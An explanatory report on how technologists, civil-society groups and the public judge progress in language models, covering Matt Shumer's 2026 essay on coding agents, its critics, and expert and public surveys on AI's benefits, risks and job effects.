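# How technologists and civil society judge the impact of improving language models

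## Who disagrees about AI progress, and about what?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use these models to answer questions, write, code and operate software, and the models have quickly been getting better at all of this. Developers, campaign groups and the general public often draw different conclusions from the improvement. Part of the disagreement is about what the models can do, but a good deal of it is about other subjects, such as how soon office work will change or who will be worse off. People often switch between these subjects without noticing. An essay from February 2026 and the replies to it are a useful example of the disagreement.

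### Shumer's essay

Matt Shumer is co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, a company that sells an AI writing assistant. In the second week of February 2026 he posted the roughly 5,000-word "Something Big Is Happening" on the social network X, and the magazine Fortune ran a shortened version. Within days the post had more than 80 million views on X, according to the Bloomberg Opinion column *The AI panic ignores something important* (Olson, 2026), though *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) notes that X's view counts are not always reliable.

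Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, wrote about coding agents. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions and reading the results, while ordinary software keeps the cycle going. Shumer wrote that he could describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to finished work that needed no corrections. By his account, the agent wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through its buttons and fixed what fell short before handing it over. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, both released on 5 February, prompted the essay. Shumer said the OpenAI model had something that felt like judgment, even taste, in a passage that Manton (2026) reproduces in *AI and taste*.

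He wrote that what had happened to his own job would happen to jobs in law, finance, medicine, accounting and customer service within one to five years, and perhaps sooner. He cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs over the same period.

Shumer opened with a comparison to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and most others thought them odd. About three weeks later, everybody's life had changed. He placed his readers in the "this seems overblown" phase of something bigger. The analogy implies that people close to the technology have noticed something real before everyone else and that everyone else will feel it very soon, but the first claim could easily be true even if the second is false.

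### What the critics replied

Olson found no data in the essay's 4,783 words suggesting that AI would soon put millions of professionals out of work, and called it "more testimony than evidence". In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science and a prominent sceptic of language models, made a similar complaint about the essay's coding claims. He noted that Shumer relied on a well-known benchmark from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI can complete on its own, but did not mention that the benchmark requires success only half the time.

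Both critics also cited a 2025 METR trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. The trial's speed result is out of date, since it predates the agents Shumer described. The trial is still relevant to his account because, as Marcus pointed out, the developers believed the tools had saved them time. A developer's sincere report of how much an agent helps is therefore weak evidence of how much it helps. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, added that a founder who evaluates these tools for a living is about the least representative user there is.

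Shumer's *My GPT-5.3-Codex Review* (2026), which he had published on 5 February, is a better check on the essay. In the essay, he tells the agent roughly what an app should do and leaves the design to it. In the review, he writes extremely detailed prompts and sets pass/fail tests before leaving the model to work, and he credits the tests with turning it into "a different class of tool". He also reports that the model is not strong at visual design and that it had broken agent systems he cared about. The accounts overlap, since he praises the model in the review for guessing well where his instructions ran out. But a developer who specifies the work and writes the tests is still doing part of the technical job that he describes in the essay as gone.

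Others shared Shumer's narrower view that coding agents had improved sharply. On 4 January the software engineer Simon Willison had written that the latest models seemed to have crossed "an invisible capability line" in coding. Willison (2026) dated the change to November 2025. He later collected similar reports, including one from Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic of coding agents. Marcus also accepted that agents had improved, and quoted a skilled programmer friend who said that an agent could now take a description and sometimes produce the right answer. Shumer had said "usually". That difference is real, but much smaller than the tone of the exchange suggests. It also concerns models that are now old. By November 2026 Willison was writing about three such turning points in twelve months.

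Pavón observed that the valuation of Shumer's company rises with the public's sense of urgency, but added that this does not make Shumer wrong. Marcus recalled that Shumer's earlier claims about a model of his own had failed to replicate. However, Shumer urged readers to subscribe to OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, not his own, though he did ask them to follow him on X. Financial interest is also a poor guide to which forecast a person will make. Fortune (2026) reported in May that David George, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of Silicon Valley's most influential investment firms, had called the AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy", the opposite of Amodei's conclusion.

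Pavón objected to the pandemic analogy on the grounds that a virus spreads regardless of human institutions, whereas AI reaches people through markets, procurement cycles, liability rules and organisational inertia. Pavón seems right about the speed of disruption, and Shumer partly concedes the point. He wrote that the disruption would take time to spread through the economy, and he listed licensed accountability and heavy regulation among the things that give workers more time. Pavón's argument does not address the analogy's other claim, that insiders noticed first.

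### Four judgements

The quarrel is easier to follow once the questions in it come apart. There are four:

1. **Ability:** what can the systems do now?
2. **Pace:** how fast will they improve?
3. **Consequences:** what follows for work and society?
4. **Value:** are the results good, and for whom?

Ability is the most testable, but people still mean different things by it. Capability means what a system can do when it is well set up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Shumer, who ran tests and wrote detailed prompts, was reporting on capability. Someone who types a vague request into a free chatbot learns how that chatbot performs in casual use. Reliability adds another ambiguity. If a model finishes five-hour tasks half the time, one person can say that it does five-hour tasks and another that it can't be trusted with them, and both are consistent with the result. Marcus and Shumer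 disagreed partly in this way.

Judgements about the pace of AI progress depend on assumptions about the future that present tests can't settle. According to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, Shumer extended METR's trend in the longer original version of the essay, predicting that agents would work alone for days at a time within a year, weeks within two years and months within three. Pavón replied that exponential trends in technology don't hold indefinitely, and that limits on data and diminishing returns on computing power could slow this one.

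Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, argued that progress in coding carries over slowly to other work because code is easier to verify. Bad code fails to compile or fails its tests, so an agent can correct itself, and a company can automatically train the next model on the results. Legal work has no equivalent automatic check. Kahn pointed to GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, on which human experts agreed with one another about the quality of AI outputs only 71% of the time and the automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. He concluded that an automatic check on professional work might be wrong in a third of cases. That is probably too strong, since two lawyers can rank a pair of memos differently when both memos are sound. His main point, that a weaker signal of quality makes both training and supervision harder,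 still holds.

Kahn is hard to classify as a sceptic. He had written a book predicting that AI would massively transform knowledge work by 2029, which falls within Shumer's range of one to five years. He disputed the prediction of full automation on that schedule.

Experts disagree most about what consequences will follow from AI's abilities. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading* took Shumer's account of his own work at face value but rejected his forecast, because somebody still has to sign off on AI's work, accept liability and retrain staff. Its example was radiology, where the number of doctors grew during nearly a decade of predictions that software would soon replace them. In June, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined software engineering, which has very few regulatory barriers. In an essay that Willison (2026) quoted, they argued that there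 was already enough evidence to reject the idea that mass layoffs follow once AI capability reaches some threshold.

David Oks gave a more theoretical version of the argument, which Daigle quotes at length in *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job*. Suppose a model drafts contracts better than any lawyer. A firm still has reason to employ the lawyer if the two together produce better contracts than the model alone. So AI could be better than people at every task without making them redundant. But this holds only if what the person adds is worth more than their salary. That may stop being true for some jobs, and the theory gives no way to tell which. The economists Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI will reshape the value of human expertise and not simply eliminate jobs, but their scenarios range from gradual automation to the complete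 obsolescence of human labour.

Two of the replies to Shumer show that people who agree about what AI can do can still disagree sharply about its value. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) accepted that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed. They thought this might be the greatest democratising event of all time, because anyone with a phone could now build software. They objected that Shumer's pandemic comparison would frighten legislators into restricting AI, and asked for tax credits for training workers and laws protecting a right to use AI.

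In her newsletter essay *#256*, Haley Nahman also accepted much of the claim about AI's capabilities. She believed that the latest models would surprise many people and might fundamentally change white-collar work, and she thought that people who still dismissed chatbots as "hallucinating" were out of date. But she rejected the idea of life in Shumer's essay, in which reading, writing and deciding count only as outputs that a machine might produce faster. She also noted that Shumer's advice for surviving mass unemployment was to buy a subscription and get a head start on other people, and that it included no policy.

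The "for whom" part came from *If You're Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics*, on the technology blog Techdirt. Techdirt recommended the essay as a description of how fast the models were changing, but criticised it for leaving out the people AI harms: residents of Black neighbourhoods near polluting data centres, and workers whose employers see AI as a way to break unions. A new benchmark result would not resolve Nahman's or Techdirt's objections, because neither disputed the earlier results.

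### The groups, and the splits inside them

Technologists are the laboratory staff, academic researchers and engineers who build AI or study it technically. Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as campaign groups, unions, churches and policy institutes, together with the scholars who work with them. The public means adults in general, and a campaign group's position is not evidence of what most of them think.

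Members of each of these groups differ among themselves. Laboratory staff can work with models before release and have a stake in their employer's success, while academics often have neither early access nor such a stake. Safety researchers, who study how AI might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, work in both settings and tend to think that models are highly capable and to be alarmed by this. Technologists also disagree about the danger. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a technologist who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), also a technologist, defended Coxon against personal attacks in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* and valued his testimony about what laboratory staff think. But he told readers not to worry about that scenario, and argued that constant attention to the end of the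 world had made AI's present harms worse.

Civil society is at least as divided. It includes enthusiasts such as Chilson and Frazier, who write from the Abundance Institute, a policy institute. Some critics of the industry doubt claims about what AI can do. A piece from the LPE Project, a network of scholars of law and political economy, criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for believing that chatbots could replace tens of millions of workers. It argued that the danger was a financial bubble, which would burst because people had overestimated AI. Other campaigners fully accept the claims about AI's capabilities and want development halted for that reason. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter that described the models as becoming competitive with humans at general tasks and asked laboratories to pause the training of more powerful ones for at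 least six months. Academic AI researchers and company heads also signed it, so the views of technologists and civil society overlap.

The journalist Casey Newton sorted the AI debate into two camps, "AI is fake and sucks" and "AI is real and dangerous", which Karpf discusses in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. Each label combines a view of what AI can do with a view of whether it is good. The scheme leaves out Chilson and Frazier, who think AI is real and very good. It also suggests that people who dislike the industry will naturally doubt AI's capabilities, but Nahman dislikes the industry without doubting them.

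### How surveys choose their respondents

Essays show which positions exist, but it takes a survey to learn how many people hold them, and its results depend heavily on how the respondents were selected.

A probability sample is drawn at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as every residential address in a country. Each person has a known chance of selection, so statisticians can calculate how far the result is likely to stray from the truth by luck alone. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people, that margin is about three percentage points either way at the usual 95% confidence level. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered, often through an online advertisement and for a small reward, and nobody knows what chance a given adult had of joining. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, or counting some answers more heavily until the panel matches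 the population on traits such as age, sex and education.

Weighting corrects a survey sample only for the traits it includes. Suppose half of all adults use a chatbot, and 60% of users and 20% of non-users think well of AI. True approval is then 40%. People who answer online surveys for rewards are probably more comfortable with software than average, so suppose 70% of the panel are users. The panel would then show 48% approval. If the extra users are spread evenly across ages and education levels, weighting by age and education won't reduce this error. Recruiting ten times as many volunteers the same way would only narrow the margin of error around 48%.

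Probability samples have a milder form of the same problem, because many of the people selected never reply, and those who do may differ from those who don't. But the initial selection is at least random. Opt-in surveys are less reliable for exact percentages, though they can be useful for comparing two wordings of a question if the wordings are assigned at random, or for following a trend if the panel's make-up stays steady.

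Technologists are harder to sample because no complete register of them exists. Researchers have to pick a substitute, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, and their choice determines whether the "experts" in the headline are mostly professors or mostly company engineers.

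## How far apart are AI experts and the public when asked the same questions?

Few researchers have put the same questions to AI experts and the general public. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) has the best sample of the public. Pew, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed a probability sample of 5,410 adults in August 2024. Between August and October it also surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States, whom it found by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

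In the table, the forecasts are for the next 20 years, and "highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI is more likely to harm than benefit them personally | 15% | 43% |
| AI will have a good effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a good effect on the United States | 56% | 17% |
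| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
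| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

The gap on personal benefit is the widest in the table, but it is weak evidence of disagreement because each person was answering about their own life. An AI researcher who expects to gain from AI and a cashier who expects to lose from it may both be right. A third of the public said they weren't sure, but this uncertainty explains little of the gap, since among people who chose benefit or harm, 84% of experts and 36% of the public chose benefit. The question about the United States is a better test of disagreement because everyone was judging the same country, and experts were 39 points more positive on it.

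### Jobs and society

The 73% and 23% in the table come from a Pew question about AI's effect on how people do their jobs, not on how many jobs there will be. The figures are easy to misread, and The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) presented them as views of AI's impact on the job market. Experts were much less optimistic when Pew asked about the number of jobs. Only 19% expected more jobs and 33% expected little difference, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index. An expert can consistently believe that AI will improve how people work and also reduce the number of jobs.

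For some occupations, experts were at least as pessimistic as the public. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers. For truck drivers, 62% of experts expected losses, compared with 33% of the public. The public was more likely than experts to expect job losses for musicians, teachers and doctors, though fewer than half of either group did.

A survey of AI researchers found a similar divide over AI's benefits in general. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,260 replies from people who had published AI papers, collected in June and July 2024, with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives,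 compared with 36% of the public. The comparison is less exact than Pew's because the researchers worked in 92 countries and answered the year after the public did. Researchers based in Britain gave broadly similar answers to the others, so geography is probably not the main reason for the difference.

However, some practitioners are much less optimistic than Pew's experts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals who worked on AI, along with 212 members of the public, in 2025. Of the practitioners, 33% had a favourable view of AI's long-term effect on society, compared with 10% of the public. About half of the practitioners thought the effect would be negative. The share of practitioners with a favourable view was 23 points higher than the public's in the same survey and 23 points lower than that of Pew's experts.

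The expert samples' results may differ for several reasons. Most of Loakman and Lin's respondents lived in Europe, they answered about a year later than Pew's, and the researchers recruited them differently. The wording could also matter, because Loakman and Lin asked how people perceived AI's impact "to change long-term", which someone could take as asking whether things will get better or worse from here, while Pew asked whether the impact over 20 years would be positive or negative.

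A scale from positive to negative also hides people who expect both a lot of good and a lot of harm. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they rated risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 41% of the scientists were ambivalent, meaning that they saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. AI experts can therefore be more optimistic than the public and still be worried.

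### Shared worries

Experts and the public in Pew's survey agreed on more than the concerns in the table. Only about one in ten people in each group expected AI to have a good effect on elections, and few in either group expected it to help the news. Most people in both groups had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively (53% of experts and 62% of the public).

The groups also gave similar answers about whether American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts, 55% had little or no confidence that they would, compared with 59% of the public. Experts at private companies were less doubtful than both the public and experts at universities. Of those at private companies, 39% had little or no confidence, compared with 60% of those at universities.

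O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers and the British public which negative effects AI could have, and both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction. The agreement about harms surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, who had expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's.

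They also asked researchers to describe in their own words what worried them most. About 11% described malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% the effect on jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. The survey team takes this as a sign that their colleagues see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. That conclusion seems too strong, because someone who worries most about misinformation might still think extinction is possible. In addition, 51% of the same respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. The survey didn't define that term, but people generally use it for AI that can match humans across most kinds of intellectual work.

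### Consent and creativity

Loakman and Lin found that 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public thought companies should be allowed to train models on "publicly available data" without consent, while 64% of practitioners and 90% of the public were opposed. The question gave social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos as examples of this data, but Loakman and Lin discuss the result as a view about copyrighted work, which makes up much of the text that language models learn from.

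O'Donovan and colleagues found no gap between researchers and the public on whether AI companies should need permission to train on people's work. In their survey, 47% of academic researchers and 43% of industry researchers wanted companies to train only on work whose creators had given explicit permission. In a British poll, 37% of the public chose this option, but a quarter answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Among those with an opinion, about half of the researchers and half of the public wanted explicit permission.

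The practitioners in the two studies gave similar answers. About two-thirds in each wanted some limit on training data, and between a quarter and a third would have let companies use anything publicly available. But the samples of the public differ. Loakman and Lin found theirs partly through Reddit and SurveySwap, a site for recruiting survey respondents, so they may have been unusually hostile to AI companies. The 27-point gap is therefore poor evidence about the general public.

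Loakman and Lin also asked whether AI systems can be creative. 32% of practitioners and 74% of the public strongly denied it. On a five-point scale, practitioners averaged 2.5, which still leans against the idea, and the public averaged 1.5. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may count any new combination of ideas as creative, while other people expect intention and experience behind it. If so, two people could agree about how good a language model's poem is and still disagree about whether the model is creative.

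### Likelihood, risk, benefit and value

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 German adults and 119 academic AI experts about each part of their judgment separately, which helps show how people get from expectations to an overall verdict. A peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026.

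They wrote 71 short statements about AI in ten years' time, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person saw a random 15 and rated each one on these scales:

- **Likelihood:** will this happen within ten years?
- **Risk:** how risky is it for you personally?
- **Benefit:** is it useless or useful?
- **Value:** if it came true, would it be negative or positive?

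The researchers also asked about harm to society, but left it out of the analysis because the answers followed those on personal risk so closely. They converted the six-point scales to a range from −100 to +100, so one step on the original scale equals 40 points.

On average, experts rated the statements as more likely to come true than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more beneficial (15 against −5). On value, the experts averaged −4 and the public −20, a difference of less than half a step. Both averages were negative, but that depends on how many gloomy statements were on the list. The two groups tended to favor the same statements, with a correlation of 0.86 between their value ratings across the 71 statements, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

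Experts were much more confident than the public that AI would favour certain groups of people (67 against 13) and that criminals would misuse it (91 against 68), so they were not simply more optimistic. The public was more likely to believe that humans would lose control of AI (18 against −24). The groups also differed over whether AI would create valuable artworks that people trade for money (57 against 15), a prediction that doesn't depend on what counts as creative.

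Experts and the public both thought it likely that "AI destroys many jobs", with average ratings of 57 and 46, but they disagreed about whether this would be bad. Experts rated its value at 3, roughly neutral, while the public rated it at −34.

Ratings of single statements are uncertain for two reasons. First, each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 25 experts rated each one, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 25 points either way. Second, some of the public probably answered carelessly or avoided the ends of the scale, and either habit would pull the public's averages towards the middle. On average, the public gave the destruction of humanity a value of only −43, compared with −81 among experts, and it's hard to believe that many people think extinction would be only moderately bad. Brauner and colleagues took the wider spread of the experts' ratings as a sign of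 more nuanced views, but careless answers from the public would produce the same contrast.

The researchers then estimated how much weight each group gave to risk and benefit. They used linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict one rating from others. With the ratings on a scale from −1 to +1, the results were:

- Experts: value = −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit
- Public: value = −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

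Perceived benefit had 3.19 times as much influence as perceived risk on experts' value ratings, and 1.95 times as much on the public's. If two members of the public saw the same benefits but one saw 10 points more risk, the equation would predict that person's value rating to be 3.6 points lower. For two experts, the difference would be about 2 points.

Experts value AI more than the public does mainly because they see less risk and more benefit in it, and very little of the gap comes from how they weigh the two. Putting the public's average ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' equation gives a value of −0.20, almost exactly what the public actually gave.

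Even the difference in weights depends on the method. The equations above measure whether people who see more risk in AI overall also value it less. When the researchers compared statements instead of people, to see whether the riskier ones got lower value ratings, the weight on risk was nearly identical in the two groups (0.48 for experts and 0.50 for the public). Experts still gave somewhat more weight to benefit than the public did.

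### Who counted as an expert

The word "expert" covers quite different people in these studies. Pew Research Center drew its experts from conferences on research, business, policy, social science and ethics, so some of them probably study AI's effects rather than build it. Pew did not weight their answers because it had no register of the profession to weight against. It also had too few experts from nonprofit organisations to report their views separately.

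O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers, and 7.6% responded. Of those whose answers they used, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 researchers, starting with their own academic networks, and most participants lived in Germany. Just over half of their 119 experts described themselves as "well-informed" or as having basic knowledge, rather than as experts. Loakman and Lin let people identify themselves as practitioners and kept those who rated their own knowledge of AI at least three out of five.

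None of these samples represents the staff of the leading AI laboratories, whose claims about progress get the most attention. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), another survey of AI researchers and the public, recommends studying the developers of the most advanced systems specifically. None of the studies sampled civil society groups.

The public samples also vary in quality. Pew recruited its survey panel at random. Loakman and Lin criticise Pew for using a panel, which they think caused substantial response bias, but they recruited their own public sample through email lists, social media and volunteers passing the survey on, and 30% of that sample worked in technology outside AI. They found no significant difference between these people and the rest, which makes the imbalance slightly less of a concern. Brauner and colleagues used a commercial panel whose members received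 about one euro each, and matched it to the German population on age, gender, region and social position.

The experts were also mostly men in every sample where researchers reported gender, and men tend to be more positive about AI. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to be good for the country. The share among all experts was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of them were men. Weighting men and women equally would lower the overall share to about 50%, still far above the public's 17%. Female experts were more positive than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected AI to be good for the country.

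Researchers in different countries recruited experts in different ways, and each time the experts were more positive about AI than the public, so the direction of the gap seems reliable. The size of the gap is much less certain. On the most similar questions about AI's effect on society, it was 39 points in Pew's survey and 23 in Loakman and Lin's.

The answers are also old. Pew questioned its experts in 2024, as did O'Donovan and colleagues, and Brauner and colleagues had published their first results by the end of that year. These experts were therefore judging AI before the jump in coding agents, which Willison dated to November 2025. Loakman and Lin's respondents answered later, during 2025, but few of them could have had much experience with the newer agents.

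### Is the gap widening?

The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (April 2026) described a "widening gulf" between the people building AI and the people living with it. The report it covered, Stanford HAI's AI Index, does show a wide gap. In the Index, 84% of experts and 44% of the public expect AI to have a good effect on medical care, and 61% of experts and 24% of the public expect the same for schools.

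But these are Pew's figures from 2024, republished in a 2026 report. Showing that a gap is widening requires measuring both groups at least twice, with the same questions and comparable samples. The Index's charts of this comparison include only one round of expert answers, and none of the studies above provides a second.

Changes in public opinion are better documented than changes in expert opinion, because Pew has surveyed the public repeatedly and found that concern has grown since 2021. The gap could still have narrowed if experts' concern grew more. For example, if the share expecting AI to have a good effect on the country fell from 17% to 12% among the public and from 56% to 45% among experts, the gap would shrink from 39 points to 33.

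Pew's 39-point gap from 2024 and Loakman and Lin's 23-point gap from 2025 come from studies with different samples and wording. Those differences could explain the smaller gap just as easily as a real change in opinion, so comparing the studies doesn't show whether experts and the public are converging.

The AI Index draws on other surveys that include experts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap* reports that 51% of American adults and 34% of experts expected AI to harm social and emotional intelligence, while the groups were almost level on mental well-being (55% and 53%). These questions differ from Pew's, so they can't show how answers to Pew's survey have changed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts predicted much faster AI progress than the public did across 68 forecasts. A panel that returns to the same experts could show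 whether their forecasts are moving away from the public's. But people can come to expect faster progress without becoming more hopeful about the results, so researchers would still need to ask Pew's questions again.

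## What harms do members of the public expect, and how reliable are the surveys?

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the percentages from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, including those for two age groups whose answers moved in opposite directions.

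| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, aged 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

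Almost all of the increase in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, while ChatGPT was becoming widely known. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and started with a short definition, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Pew later changed the wording, but that probably doesn't explain the increase, because the December 2022 survey already used the new wording and got nearly the same result as in 2021.

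The share of people who are more concerned than excited has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, while language models have gone from answering questions to working for hours as agents. But concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64, so the two shifts largely cancelled out. The question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is frightened now would give the same answer both times.

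Answers to Pew's questions about particular effects changed more. The share of adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Pew surveyed another 5,273 adults in October, and *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports sharp rises in the shares expecting AI to harm the environment and schools, mostly because of young adults, and more worry that AI is moving too fast. An AP-NORC poll published the same month, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

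Other pollsters' trends look different from Pew's. Bentley University and Gallup found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026. The share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, also found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen from 44% to 55%, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*.

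Americans probably became more negative about AI in 2026, though their answers to Pew's main question barely changed. The surveys don't support the stronger claim that each improvement in AI has made the public more worried. From 2023 to 2025, while the models were improving quickly, Pew's total was flat and Gallup's respondents became more positive.

### How the answer options change the result

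*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from 2026, all with probability samples. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey, but the gap varied a lot. The table shows four of the five, including the one reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.

| Survey | What people judged | Negative | Positive |
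|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Their feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | Whether AI does more harm or good | nearly 40% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI's effect on the country over ten years | 42% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Whether AI will do more harm or good in their lives | 55% | 34% |

Roser points out that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, and that fewer then report a positive view. In Pew's survey, 37% said they were equally concerned and excited. Quinnipiac's respondents mostly picked a side, and the positive share was 25 points higher than Pew's, while the negative share was only 3 points higher. This suggests that many people in the middle lean towards AI when they have to choose. The comparison is loose, since somebody can be more concerned than excited about AI and still expect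 it to do more good than harm. But Pew's ratio of more than five concerned people to each excited one shouldn't be read as five opponents of AI for each supporter, since Quinnipiac's ratio of negative to positive answers was less than two to one.

Roser's title is also slightly too strong. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults through a commercial online panel in October 2025. Of these, 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse. The mention of science may have made people think of medical research, and the survey's introduction had given examples such as music recommendations and self-driving cars. When the same people rated AI's risks and benefits for society, 49% put the risks in the top two levels and 26% put the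 benefits there.

Small changes in wording can strongly affect how people answer polls about AI and the economy. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 42% of voters said AI hurts the national economy and 27% said it helps. In the online poll described in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026), people who expected AI to bring faster economic growth outnumbered those who didn't by 10 points. These results are compatible if people expect growth that mostly benefits somebody else. In the same online poll, negative answers about AI creating jobs led positive ones by 30 points.

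The gap between political parties also depends on the question. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a gap of 7 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found in September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought AI's risks were "very serious", a gap of 24 points. Members of both parties worry about AI, but Democrats seem to worry more intensely.

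Pollsters also have to decide whether to let people say they don't know. Eileen Yam, who works on Pew's surveys, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that Pew often offers a "not sure" option on AI, and that around a fifth of people choose it for some questions. Without that option, some of these people would presumably give an opinion they formed on the spot.

### Which harms people name

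The largest survey of the harms people expect is the Anthropic Public Record, which covered 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, paid for the survey, and the polling company YouGov collected the answers from its online panel in November and December 2025. Respondents read a list of 20 possible harms, flagged those that concerned them personally, and rated their worry about each on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so its percentages include many people who were only mildly worried.

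Job loss was the most common worry (64%), followed by what Anthropic calls cognitive dependency (56%), in which people rely on AI so much that they can no longer think for themselves. Misinformation came third (52%), and no other harm on the list worried a majority. More people worried about misuse, such as crime, surveillance and terrorism, than about AI "going rogue", or acting on its own against human wishes.

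Most people who worry about becoming dependent on AI don't seem to be dependent on it themselves. Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't. Those who worry may be thinking of their own future, or of other people, such as children at school. Educators were among the occupational groups most worried about dependency.

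Three-quarters of these people thought AI was at least as good as humans at research tasks, but nearly half wanted no AI involvement in that part of their own job. They were more willing to accept AI on tasks they thought it did well, so better performance might persuade some of them. It wouldn't reassure workers who object that a capable system could replace them.

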